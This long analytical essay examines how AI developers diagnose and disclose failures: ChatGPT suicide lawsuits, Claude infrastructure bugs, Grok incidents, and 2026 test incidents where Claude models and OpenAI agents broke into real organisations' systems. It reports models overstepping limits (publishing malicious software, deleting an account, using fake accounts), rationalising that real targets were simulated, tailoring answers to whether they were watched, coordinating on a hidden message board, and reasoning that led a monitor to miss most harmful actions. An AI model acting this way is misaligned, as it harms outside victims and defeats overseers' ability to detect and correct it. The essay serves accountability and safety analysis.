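In its court response on 25 November 2025, OpenAI argued that Raine's full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. It also attributed the harm to his "misuse" of ChatGPT, since its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing"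 because, he said, it blamed Raine for using the chatbot as it was programmed to act, according to Carrier Management (2025).

OpenAI's strongest argument concerns Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, which bear directly on causation, and a court should hear about them. The 100 referrals are weaker evidence, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give dangerous replies in between. The appeal to the terms of use may matter in law but doesn't explain the fault. OpenAI had built safeguards for people, "especially teens", whose conversations turned to such subjects, so it plainly expected these users.

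Both sides also chose which conversations to show. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint quoted selected portions of the chats without enough context. It cited privacy and gave the court the transcripts under seal, which kept them from the public. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. A court can therefore make public evidence that a developer would not have released on its own, although in this case the privacy at stake was the family's.

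Seven more lawsuits, filed in November 2025, claimed that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or harmful delusions, including some people with no earlier mental health problems (Fortune, 2025). After a hearing in January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases, including *Raine* (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Florida became the first US state to sue in June, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026).

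The number of lawsuits is poor evidence of how often ChatGPT caused harm, since publicity and lawyers' interest also affect how many are filed. The early rulings have dealt mostly with procedure. In April 2026, for example, a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and then himself, pursue a case alongside one brought for her estate in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that he allowed this because the two cases raised different questions. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

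OpenAI has often responded publicly to newer cases by pointing out that it no longer offers the model involved. Sam Nelson died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, and his parents sued the company. A spokesman said Nelson had used an earlier version that was no longer available, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026). This somewhat reassures current users, but it does not address whether the earlier version was safe to sell.

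The same reply is least satisfactory in the case of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died on 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports her parents' allegation that the model designed a plan, which no doctor had approved, for her to come off her medication over about 25 days. These claims are unproven, and OpenAI had not yet answered them in court. If they are true, the harm came from a model that the company had removed once before and brought back.

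### Good and bad reasons to keep a flawed model

OpenAI had legitimate reasons to restore GPT‑4o. People relied on it for their work, and suddenly removing a chatbot can distress users who are emotionally attached to it. No court had found that the model caused a death. A developer that withdrew every model named in a lawsuit could soon have none left to offer, and users would lose products that help most of them.

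Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI found GPT‑4o worse than the updated GPT‑5 in difficult conversations. OpenAI published that result in October 2025 and kept GPT‑4o on sale for more than three months afterwards. The company also announced that it was redirecting sensitive conversations to safer models, which could have removed much of the risk. The best justification for keeping GPT‑4o would be a figure showing how well this redirection worked for its remaining users, but outsiders cannot calculate it.

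Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a developer restored a flawed model because users wanted it or because the developer was reluctant to admit error. Managers may defend a product because they chose it, although experiments on commitment to past choices give mixed results. A developer can make its motives easier to judge by setting an end date when it restores a flawed model, and by publishing the rate of harmful replies alongside the evidence that users like it. When OpenAI brought back GPT‑4o in August 2025, it mainly cited what users wanted, so its reasons were much easier to find than any measurement of the danger.

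A dispute over whether a chatbot caused harm justifies caution in assigning blame, but it is a weaker reason to delay fixing the chatbot. OpenAI denied in court that ChatGPT caused Raine's death and also strengthened its safeguards. On the day Raine's family sued, the company published a list of improvements it hoped to make.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

Faults in the hardware and software that run a model are easier to explain. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic published a postmortem on 17 September that traced the decline to three overlapping bugs, none of which involved a change to the models' training.

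The first bug began on 5 August and sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 until a routine change on 29 August made it much worse. The second bug, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third came from a fault in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for a chip, and could stop the model from choosing the most likely next word.

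Anthropic was slow to detect the faults. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests and had failed to connect a surge of complaints on 29 August with a change made that day. It fixed the routing bug on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began, but didn't finish extending the fix to all platforms until the middle of the month. It rolled back the second bug on 2 September and addressed the third bug one model at a time.

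Anthropic kept looking for other instances after those repairs. On 12 September it rolled back the code behind the third bug for Claude Opus 3, because users were still complaining. It did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it could not reproduce the fault there. The postmortem described three problems, one more than an earlier notice on Anthropic's status page.

According to the postmortem, the routing bug initially affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, and 16 per cent in the worst hour. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic could have played down the fault by publishing only the first figure.

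Anthropic's account of the cause is more convincing than OpenAI's, because engineers can switch a faulty setting off and watch the errors stop. The postmortem included code related to the compiler fault, which specialists could examine. Its statement that Anthropic never lowers quality because of demand is much harder to check. Many users suspected that it did, but they would have needed the company's server records to find out.

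### xAI's explanations of Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which replies publicly to posts on the social network X. Because the replies are public, users have usually noticed faults quickly. On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The next day xAI said that someone had changed the bot's standing instructions without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process. It promised to publish those instructions, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok around the clock.

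This explanation fits the behaviour well, since one added instruction can make a chatbot keep returning to a single subject. It leaves out who made the change and why, and how one person could get round the review. Without those details, outsiders cannot trace the decision or check the company's claim that it was unauthorised.

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. Musk first said Grok had been "too compliant" with users, but on 12 July xAI apologised and blamed an update that had reactivated outdated code. It said that for 16 hours this code had added instructions to match the tone of other people's posts and not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. The company also said it had found the responsible lines by experiment, and it quoted them.

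The July account is the best of xAI's three. In it, xAI shifted the blame from users to its own instructions and described a proper way to find the cause, but did not publish the experimental results. The repairs it had promised in May, publishing the standing instructions and monitoring the bot, did not stop a harmful update from running for 16 hours.

The January 2026 failure was more serious, and xAI explained it least. From late December, users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and it often showed them in bikinis or underwear. X initially warned users that it would punish anyone who made illegal content. On 9 January it limited image requests on X to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced a block for all users on such edits of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about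 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. That does not contradict the estimate, because the group also counted people in swimwear and underwear. But his denial covered a much narrower harm than the one that had alarmed the public and regulators. A postmortem should also explain why the image tool accepted the requests, and blaming users does not explain that.

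| Episode | Who noticed first | Time to correction | Cause given | Evidence published | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o, April 2025 | OpenAI's testers had doubts; users complained after launch | Four days until the rollback began, plus one to finish | Several training changes in combination | A description of training and tests, without data | Fuller account after three days; Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported that the restored version also flattered users |
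| Claude, August to September 2025 | Users | 30 days until the first repair of the longest bug | Three infrastructure bugs | Dates, shares of traffic affected, some code | Two problems became three |
| Grok, May 2025 | Users | About a day | Unauthorised change to instructions | Standing instructions | None |
| Grok, July 2025 | Users, then xAI the same day | About 16 hours | Outdated code that added instructions | The instructions responsible | Musk had first blamed compliance with users |
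| Grok, January 2026 | Users | More than two weeks until the wider block | Misuse by users | No technical account | X tightened the restrictions in stages |

### How much to believe

A developer's statement deserves most trust when it damages the developer. OpenAI gained little by revealing that its testers had doubted the April update, and the Georgetown brief soon used that admission to argue that the company had released the model prematurely. Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate how many Claude Code users its routing bug had reached. Such admissions may win a company some goodwill, as OpenAI's did, but that benefit is small compared with the harm of giving evidence to critics and possibly to opponents in court.

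One candid admission is not a reason to trust the rest of a postmortem, which can mislead readers through the period it covers even if every sentence is accurate. In its postmortem, OpenAI called its launch decision wrong but described GG, the restored version, as the more balanced one without mentioning its flattery. Altman's post on X gave readers a clue that GG was also affected, but the postmortem did not.

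Claims about the cause need a different test, in which the developer changes the suspected factor and observes what happens. Anthropic and xAI both reported doing this in 2025. OpenAI reported only an early assessment. Its engineers had the harder task, because retraining a model requires far more resources than editing an instruction. OpenAI could still have published HH's results on the flattery test it built afterwards, alongside those of GG and the version before GG. Comparing the three would have shown whether the rollback went back far enough.

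The later sources have interests too. Plaintiffs want damages, their lawyers choose the worst exchanges, and anonymous employees may want to show they were right. Internal documents from the time of the decision would be better evidence than anyone's recollection. In July 2025, the Georgetown group listed the documents it wanted, including the approval process for the April update, its test results and the thresholds it had to meet. The coordinated lawsuits may make some of these public, since the plaintiffs can demand records from OpenAI, but Swift expects the litigation to take years.

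## Anthropic's first and second explanations of the 2026 Claude intrusions

In July 2026, Anthropic blamed break-ins by its Claude models mainly on a badly configured test. It corrected this account within six weeks, and by September had concluded that the models had also explained away evidence and acted recklessly. It published much of the evidence behind the correction, so outsiders could obtain it without going to court.

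### The four intrusions

All four intrusions happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers to find hidden information. Irregular, an outside testing firm, built the exercises. Anthropic told each model in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open, and the models reached real organisations.

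| Model | Available to customers | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | No, but Anthropic released a later version | Entered another organisation's machine and read one person's details | Used up its allotted tokens |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Yes | Mistook a real company for the fictional one, downloaded users' data and deleted an account | Lost access |
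| Mythos 5 | To selected partners | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Ran out of time |
| Internal research model | No | Entered an unrelated organisation's system | Stopped after recognising a real company |

Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The intrusions are therefore better evidence of how the underlying models behave than of what customers are likely to experience. Anthropic's system card says that Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public, and Mythos 5 are two configurations of one model. Anthropic later ran Fable 5's safeguards on the records of the first three intrusions it had found, and the safeguards would have blocked all three. But the partners who use Mythos 5 don't have those safeguards, so this result offers them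 little reassurance.

### Three accounts in six weeks

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own security tests two days later. Anthropic identified three intrusions on 24 July, contacted Irregular and the victims on 27 July, and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two victims it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

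In its first explanation, Anthropic called the events "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and alignment is a model's tendency to act as its developer intends. Anthropic argued that the models had been led to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated.

Some facts in the same account fitted this explanation badly. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was fake. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Anthropic was encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped on its own, but cautioned that three cases were too few to establish a trend.

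Anthropic's second account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), appeared on 31 August and gave both kinds of cause. Its third, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), followed on 9 September. In it, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only basis was what Claude said.

| | 30 July | 31 August | 9 September |
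|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions covered | Three | The same three | Four |
| Size of the search | 141,006 test runs | No new total | About 481 million transcripts |
| Explanation | Mainly an operational failure | Operational failure, motivated reasoning and recklessness | A configuration error that exposed biased reasoning and recklessness |
| Evidence about the models' beliefs | Their chains of thought | Further tests under way | Chains of thought, follow-up questions, resampling and interpretability |
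| METR's part | In talks about a review | Review planned | Agreement signed |

Anthropic used "biased reasoning" to mean that the models interpreted evidence selectively to justify what they were doing, and "recklessness" to mean that they kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. It had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards.

Anthropic also changed its assessment of severity. In July it said that Opus 4.7 had caused the most serious damage. It mentioned access to several hundred rows of a company's data, but not the deleted account. In September it was most worried about Mythos 5. These judgements need not conflict, because the first concerns harm to a victim and the second concerns what the behaviour suggests about the model. Leaving out the deletion is harder to defend, because the July explanation was meant to tell the public what had happened.

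Anthropic blamed the overconfident July diagnosis partly on its wish to disclose quickly. Quick disclosure was useful here, as OpenAI's delay over the Medicare break-in shows, but Anthropic could have published the events just as fast without settling on a cause.

### A wider search and a fourth intrusion

The July search covered runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. An AI agent that helped identify those runs missed a set that also had access. According to Anthropic, staff found the missing set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The fourth intrusion, which dated from January, was in that set. The 31 August account did not mention this intrusion, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic discovered it that month. The company may have wanted to tell the victim first.

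Anthropic then widened the search about 3,400-fold to include records from training and many tests unrelated to security. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four intrusions and no others as severe.

The search found all four known intrusions again, which is reassuring, but four cases are a small sample for testing a search. A search that caught only 48 per cent of such intrusions would have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all four. The known cases probably also influenced what Anthropic told Claude to look for, so the search may be worse at finding unfamiliar ones.

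A separate test gives a more specific reason for doubt. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, which also relies on a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. If the model that reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts also read the reasoning, it could have missed other intrusions in the same way, although it did catch Mythos 5. An outside reviewer could check by re-reading a random sample with the reasoning removed.

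### Whether the models knew better

In July, Anthropic had relied on the models' chains of thought. For its September account, it tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the real internet. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each result from its commands during the intrusion, one at a time and without the preceding context. The copies judged 79 per cent of them to be evidence of a real system. During the intrusion, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real only three times, or for about 1 per cent of its actions. It had described the evidence as simulated 72 per cent of the time and otherwise did not address the question.

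The gap is large, but the copies and the original faced different conditions. The researchers asked the copies a direct question that nobody had asked the original. This matters little, because even when the original did take a position, it called the evidence real less than 2 per cent of the time. More importantly, the copies did not see the instruction saying there was no internet access. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the original's trust in a false statement from Anthropic, which is less worrying than a model inventing excuses. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by keeping the instruction and removing only the model's own earlier actions.

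The internal research model showed a smaller gap. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and classed 31 per cent of what it found as evidence that the internet was real. Fresh copies classed 66 per cent that way. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model wrongly concluded 75 per cent of the time that it was in a simulation.

#### Changing the evidence

Researchers tested the July explanation more directly by resampling. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the internet was fake, stronger evidence that the internet was real should have made it stop. The researchers added such evidence at the moment before the model committed to publishing the malicious software, and replayed the run from there. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays, as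 before.

When the researchers inserted a line saying unambiguously that the computer was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the software by the original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. What the model had been told about its surroundings therefore affected its behaviour, as Anthropic had said in July. But without such a clear statement, it would take a serious risk of harming real people.

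A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40 per cent when it came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity made it more likely to keep going.

The same method weakened the most encouraging finding of July, that the internal research model had stopped after recognising a real company. When researchers replayed the model from that point, it backed off within the next 10 actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. If every further 10 actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, the model would have had an even chance of continuing for about 120 actions. If its decisions depended on each other, as Anthropic considered possible, it might have continued for much longer.

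Opus 4.7 had a different fault, which a single explanation for all the intrusions would have hidden. It usually acknowledged that its target was real but assumed that it had permission. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model still acted against the company in about two-thirds of replays. A notice forbidding access reduced this to about 23 per cent, mostly cases of reading data, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

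#### Asking the model and looking inside it

Researchers also paused the recorded runs and questioned the models. Mythos 5 admitted possible real harm in 13 per cent of its answers under ordinary conditions, and in 27 per cent when told its answer was a private note the operators would not read. This suggests that it adjusted its answers to its audience, though Anthropic called the effect modest and found that the wording of the questions also changed the answers.

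One interpretability tool tries to describe a model's internal activity in writing. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated, the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic considered this weak evidence because the tool's descriptions can contain fabricated details. The figure would be more informative if readers knew how often the tool's descriptions suggest that a simulated environment is real.

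Anthropic said that it trusted chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This is surprising, because in July it had relied too heavily on a chain of thought. Resampling deserves more weight as evidence of why a model acted, but it also has limits. The replays began partway through runs that already contained harmful actions, which may have encouraged further harmful actions, and another Claude model simulated some of the responses from outside systems.

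AI graders also produced many of the percentages, and staff could not check every label. Anthropic therefore trusted differences between two conditions scored by the same grader more than any single rate.

### Newer models in simulated tests

To see whether later models had the same faults, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that no model could solve within the rules. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model took an action such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into another organisation's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, two of its successors.

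The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did better than either successor on the same test, with lower scores of 21 and 22 per cent, although the differences are small enough that chance may explain some of them. Both successors did clearly better than Mythos 5 on a second test, which measured attempts to break out of a closed environment. Mythos 5 tried in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 was the worst model on this test too, but its chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6, at 70 per cent.

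These rates don't estimate how often customers would see such behaviour, because an automated examiner tried to provoke it and nobody knows how often real users create similar conditions. The simulation is also flawed, because the newer models behaved harmfully only when they wrote, correctly, that the environment was fake.

A later test had a similar problem. In November Anthropic published results from Siren, in which six Claude models did routine maintenance in closed environments with deliberate weaknesses. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used forbidden resources in 25.8 per cent of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 per cent, while the newest models did so in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. But Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the newest models mentioned that they might be in a test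 in 43 to 67 per cent of scenarios, compared with 29 and 36 per cent for the two older ones. The researchers could not tell whether the newest models were more careful because of their training or because they suspected a test.

Siren also supports the view in Anthropic's July account that clearer instructions might have prevented the intrusions. Telling the models about the environment and its rules made them leave it 68 to 96 per cent less often. Even then, Mythos 5 left in nearly a quarter of cases.

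### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic looked for the origin of biased reasoning in its training data and did not find a single root cause. Mild forms appeared in roughly 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes for recent models, for example when a model decided that breaking a rule was acceptable because the tests would not check it. These forms did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training did not consistently reward them.

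A closer match to the intrusions appeared in only about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, in which the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that it was in a simulation. It was correct, because the websites in those exercises were fake. Anthropic suggested that so much practice in artificial settings may have taught its models to assume they were in a simulation whenever they were unsure. This is plausible, but the company did not test it by changing the share of simulated exercises in training.

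It did test one remedy, training exercises that present an impossible task and reward the model for accepting failure. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only the first with early exercises of this kind. The second did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it for release. The company now considers removing the exercises a mistake.

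The decision resembles OpenAI's choice of the flattering GPT‑4o update, when OpenAI also put a version that people liked ahead of a vaguer safety concern. But Anthropic has better evidence about the cause. It trained another copy from a point midway through the released Mythos 5's training, using more of these exercises, and compared the two. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning and the released model about 4.1. The experiment shows that such training reduces the fault, but not how the fault arose.

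### The British government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also caught Mythos 5 behaving this way. It reported on 4 August that agents had gone beyond the limits of its security tests in 10 of 122 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, after Anthropic had found its first three intrusions but before it announced them.

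AISI had deliberately given the models internet access in these tests, so a connection left open by mistake could not explain what Mythos 5 did there. Within a week of Anthropic's first account, an outside body had published evidence that the same model took harmful actions even when it was meant to have internet access.

Anthropic promised in September to assess these runs too, and published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October. The assessment found that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. AISI released its own investigation the same day. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model had used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos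 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

That disagreement is useful to outsiders, because either organisation alone might have presented its preferred explanation as settled. AISI could reach its own view because it had run the tests and did not need Anthropic's permission to see what had happened. But AISI also had an interest in the outcome. It had designed the tests and chosen to leave internet access on, so it might prefer to blame the model.

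### What prompted the correction

These events can be read as a success for self-audit. Anthropic found intrusions that at least two of the victims had missed, ran experiments that contradicted its first diagnosis, and admitted the error before METR had published anything about it. It also volunteered that it had chosen a less aligned version of Mythos 5 because people found it easier to use. However, these admissions were not entirely against Anthropic's interests, because it cited the intrusions in its call for the industry to slow down, and a more alarming diagnosis strengthens the case for doing so.

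The other reading is that the prospect of outside review made Anthropic search harder and write more candidly. The evidence supports this well for the larger search. Anthropic says it found the missing transcripts because it was preparing material for METR. It might have found them later anyway, but the preparation exposed a gap in the first search before METR had reported any findings. The preparation had this effect whether or not anyone at Anthropic feared METR's conclusions.

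It is harder to tell whether independent review caused the change in diagnosis. Anthropic was already discussing a review with METR on 30 July, including access to all the transcripts, and still published the milder explanation, so the prospect of review was not enough to make the first account cautious. But talks can fail, and a review was much more likely by the time Anthropic published the August and September accounts. AISI had also published its results by then, so Anthropic could expect outsiders to reject a mainly operational explanation.

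A third possible cause is that Anthropic had more time. It wrote the July account within a week of finding the intrusions, and the experiments in the September account would have taken considerably longer. A company without an outside reviewer might have run the same experiments and reached the same conclusion. The dates fit all of these explanations. To choose between them, an investigator would need to know when staff began the resampling, what earlier drafts said, and whether anyone had objected to the July wording.

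Even if Anthropic corrected itself without outside pressure, one public correction doesn't show how often developers correct mistakes in their own audits. Outsiders usually can't count the mistaken diagnoses that developers never revisit.

### METR's investigation

METR is well placed to ask those questions. According to Anthropic, the agreement announced on 9 September covers all four intrusions and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the intrusions. METR may also interview employees, who may share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, which ended on 4 November if counted from the announcement, and both sides could agree to extend it.

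METR does not appear to have published its findings on the intrusions by late November 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, released on 5 November, covers how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents. The agreement allowed for more time, so the delay is not evidence that anyone is suppressing the findings. Until METR reports, Anthropic remains the main source on why its models entered those four organisations' systems.

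## The internal and outside investigations of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

METR had already finished one investigation of this kind, at OpenAI. On 26 August 2026, METR and OpenAI each published a report on the July attack on Hugging Face, so readers can compare the developer's account with an outside one.

That July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Agents taking the test reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Most of them ran on an internal research model, and the rest on the publicly available GPT‑5.6 Sol. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were involved, and said so publicly the next day.

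### What OpenAI admitted

OpenAI published its technical report under its own name, with help from outside advisers. In a July update to its first notice of the incident, OpenAI (2026) wrote that advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike were validating its understanding of what the models had done and whom they had affected. CrowdStrike supported OpenAI's outside lawyers, so legal privilege may cover its full findings.

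The report covers events from the agents' first misuse of an internal service in the spring to OpenAI's planned remedies. OpenAI is most candid about the warnings its staff missed. In late May, OpenAI wrote, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the internal service, and responders found signs that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted its security tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

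OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The alert of 27 June looks the most serious, because staff had identified both the test and the message board and let the run continue. Yet that alert is missing from both the timeline at the end of the report and the one in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter summary that the company published the same day.

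According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as security, a harsher diagnosis than Anthropic gave in its first account of its own intrusions. But OpenAI also attributed the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". This was too reassuring, because two weeks before the August report, OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare break-in, which did not come from a hacking test. The company already knew about that case, though the people who wrote the report may not have.

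To find the cause, OpenAI searched the records of millions of training and test runs. It found that unauthorised probing of computer systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. This is better evidence of a cause than OpenAI offered for GPT‑4o's flattery, but it is still a correlation. OpenAI did not describe retraining the model without those rewards, and its summary says only that the rewarded behaviour "may have contributed".

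OpenAI also argued that its public products carry much less risk. In preliminary experiments, the standing instructions and surrounding software from those products cut the tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI again gave only the ratio, not the underlying rates.

OpenAI said that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This claim deserves more caution, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour. They should therefore catch this incident, but may do much worse on a different one.

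In the Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) found OpenAI's report notably less technical than Hugging Face's postmortem, which includes code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI included no code and did not reveal the instructions it had given the agents. It also replaced the real messages between agents, which its staff had shown in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, with a hypothetical example. The talk was detailed enough for Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, to reconstruct the sequence of events from the video.

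Forlini's complaint about the messages is fair as applied to the technical report, although OpenAI quoted several real ones in its summary. The missing instructions matter more, because readers need the exact wording to judge how plainly the agents disobeyed. The outside investigators did not print the instructions in full, but they reported that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one approved line of attack.

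### The terms of the outside investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on six days of work at OpenAI's premises over three visits. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and worked under contract to METR. The three took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models.

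The outside investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' chains of thought, and a copy of the message board containing more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data.

The outside investigators also could not run the research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and closed it to its own researchers too. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it ruled out resampling, which had overturned part of Anthropic's explanation of the intrusions by Claude.

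With a released model, reviewers could run many such tests through the public service, though they would have more trouble getting transcripts.

OpenAI started the review period on 26 June because agents first gained administrator access to the internal service that day, and ended it on 13 July because the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place then. Almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, which may be why Forlini gave the period as 7 to 13 July.

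The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they collaborated. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test's design had contributed to the incident. This was a reasonable question, but its answer was the most likely to help OpenAI.

The test itself contributed to the incident. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass. OpenAI's own figures support this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

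The agreement excluded all other questions. The exclusions are easiest to see against the seven steps of a self-audit.

| Step | OpenAI's report | Outside report |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | Describes the missed warnings and the alert of 19 July | Outside its scope |
| Contain it | Describes the shutdown of tests and models | Outside its scope |
| Search for other instances | Covers earlier training incidents and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems | Outside its scope |
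| Find the cause | Examines training, impossible tasks and long running times | Examines the agents' reasoning and the test, but not training |
| Judge the severity | Describes the access the agents gained | Examines concealment and collaboration, but not whether agents would do worse elsewhere |
| Correct it | Sets out a plan | Outside its scope |
| Tell others | Gives the dates of disclosure | Outside its scope |

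The missed warnings, the most damaging facts about OpenAI's management, therefore come from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues did not check whether OpenAI's list of these warnings was complete, or confirm any other claim in its report, which they had not seen before publication.

The investigators also had no transcripts from 13 to 19 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator control of machines that hosted the message board. OpenAI made the investigators' copy of the board on 20 July, so agents could have altered the messages before then. The investigators thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

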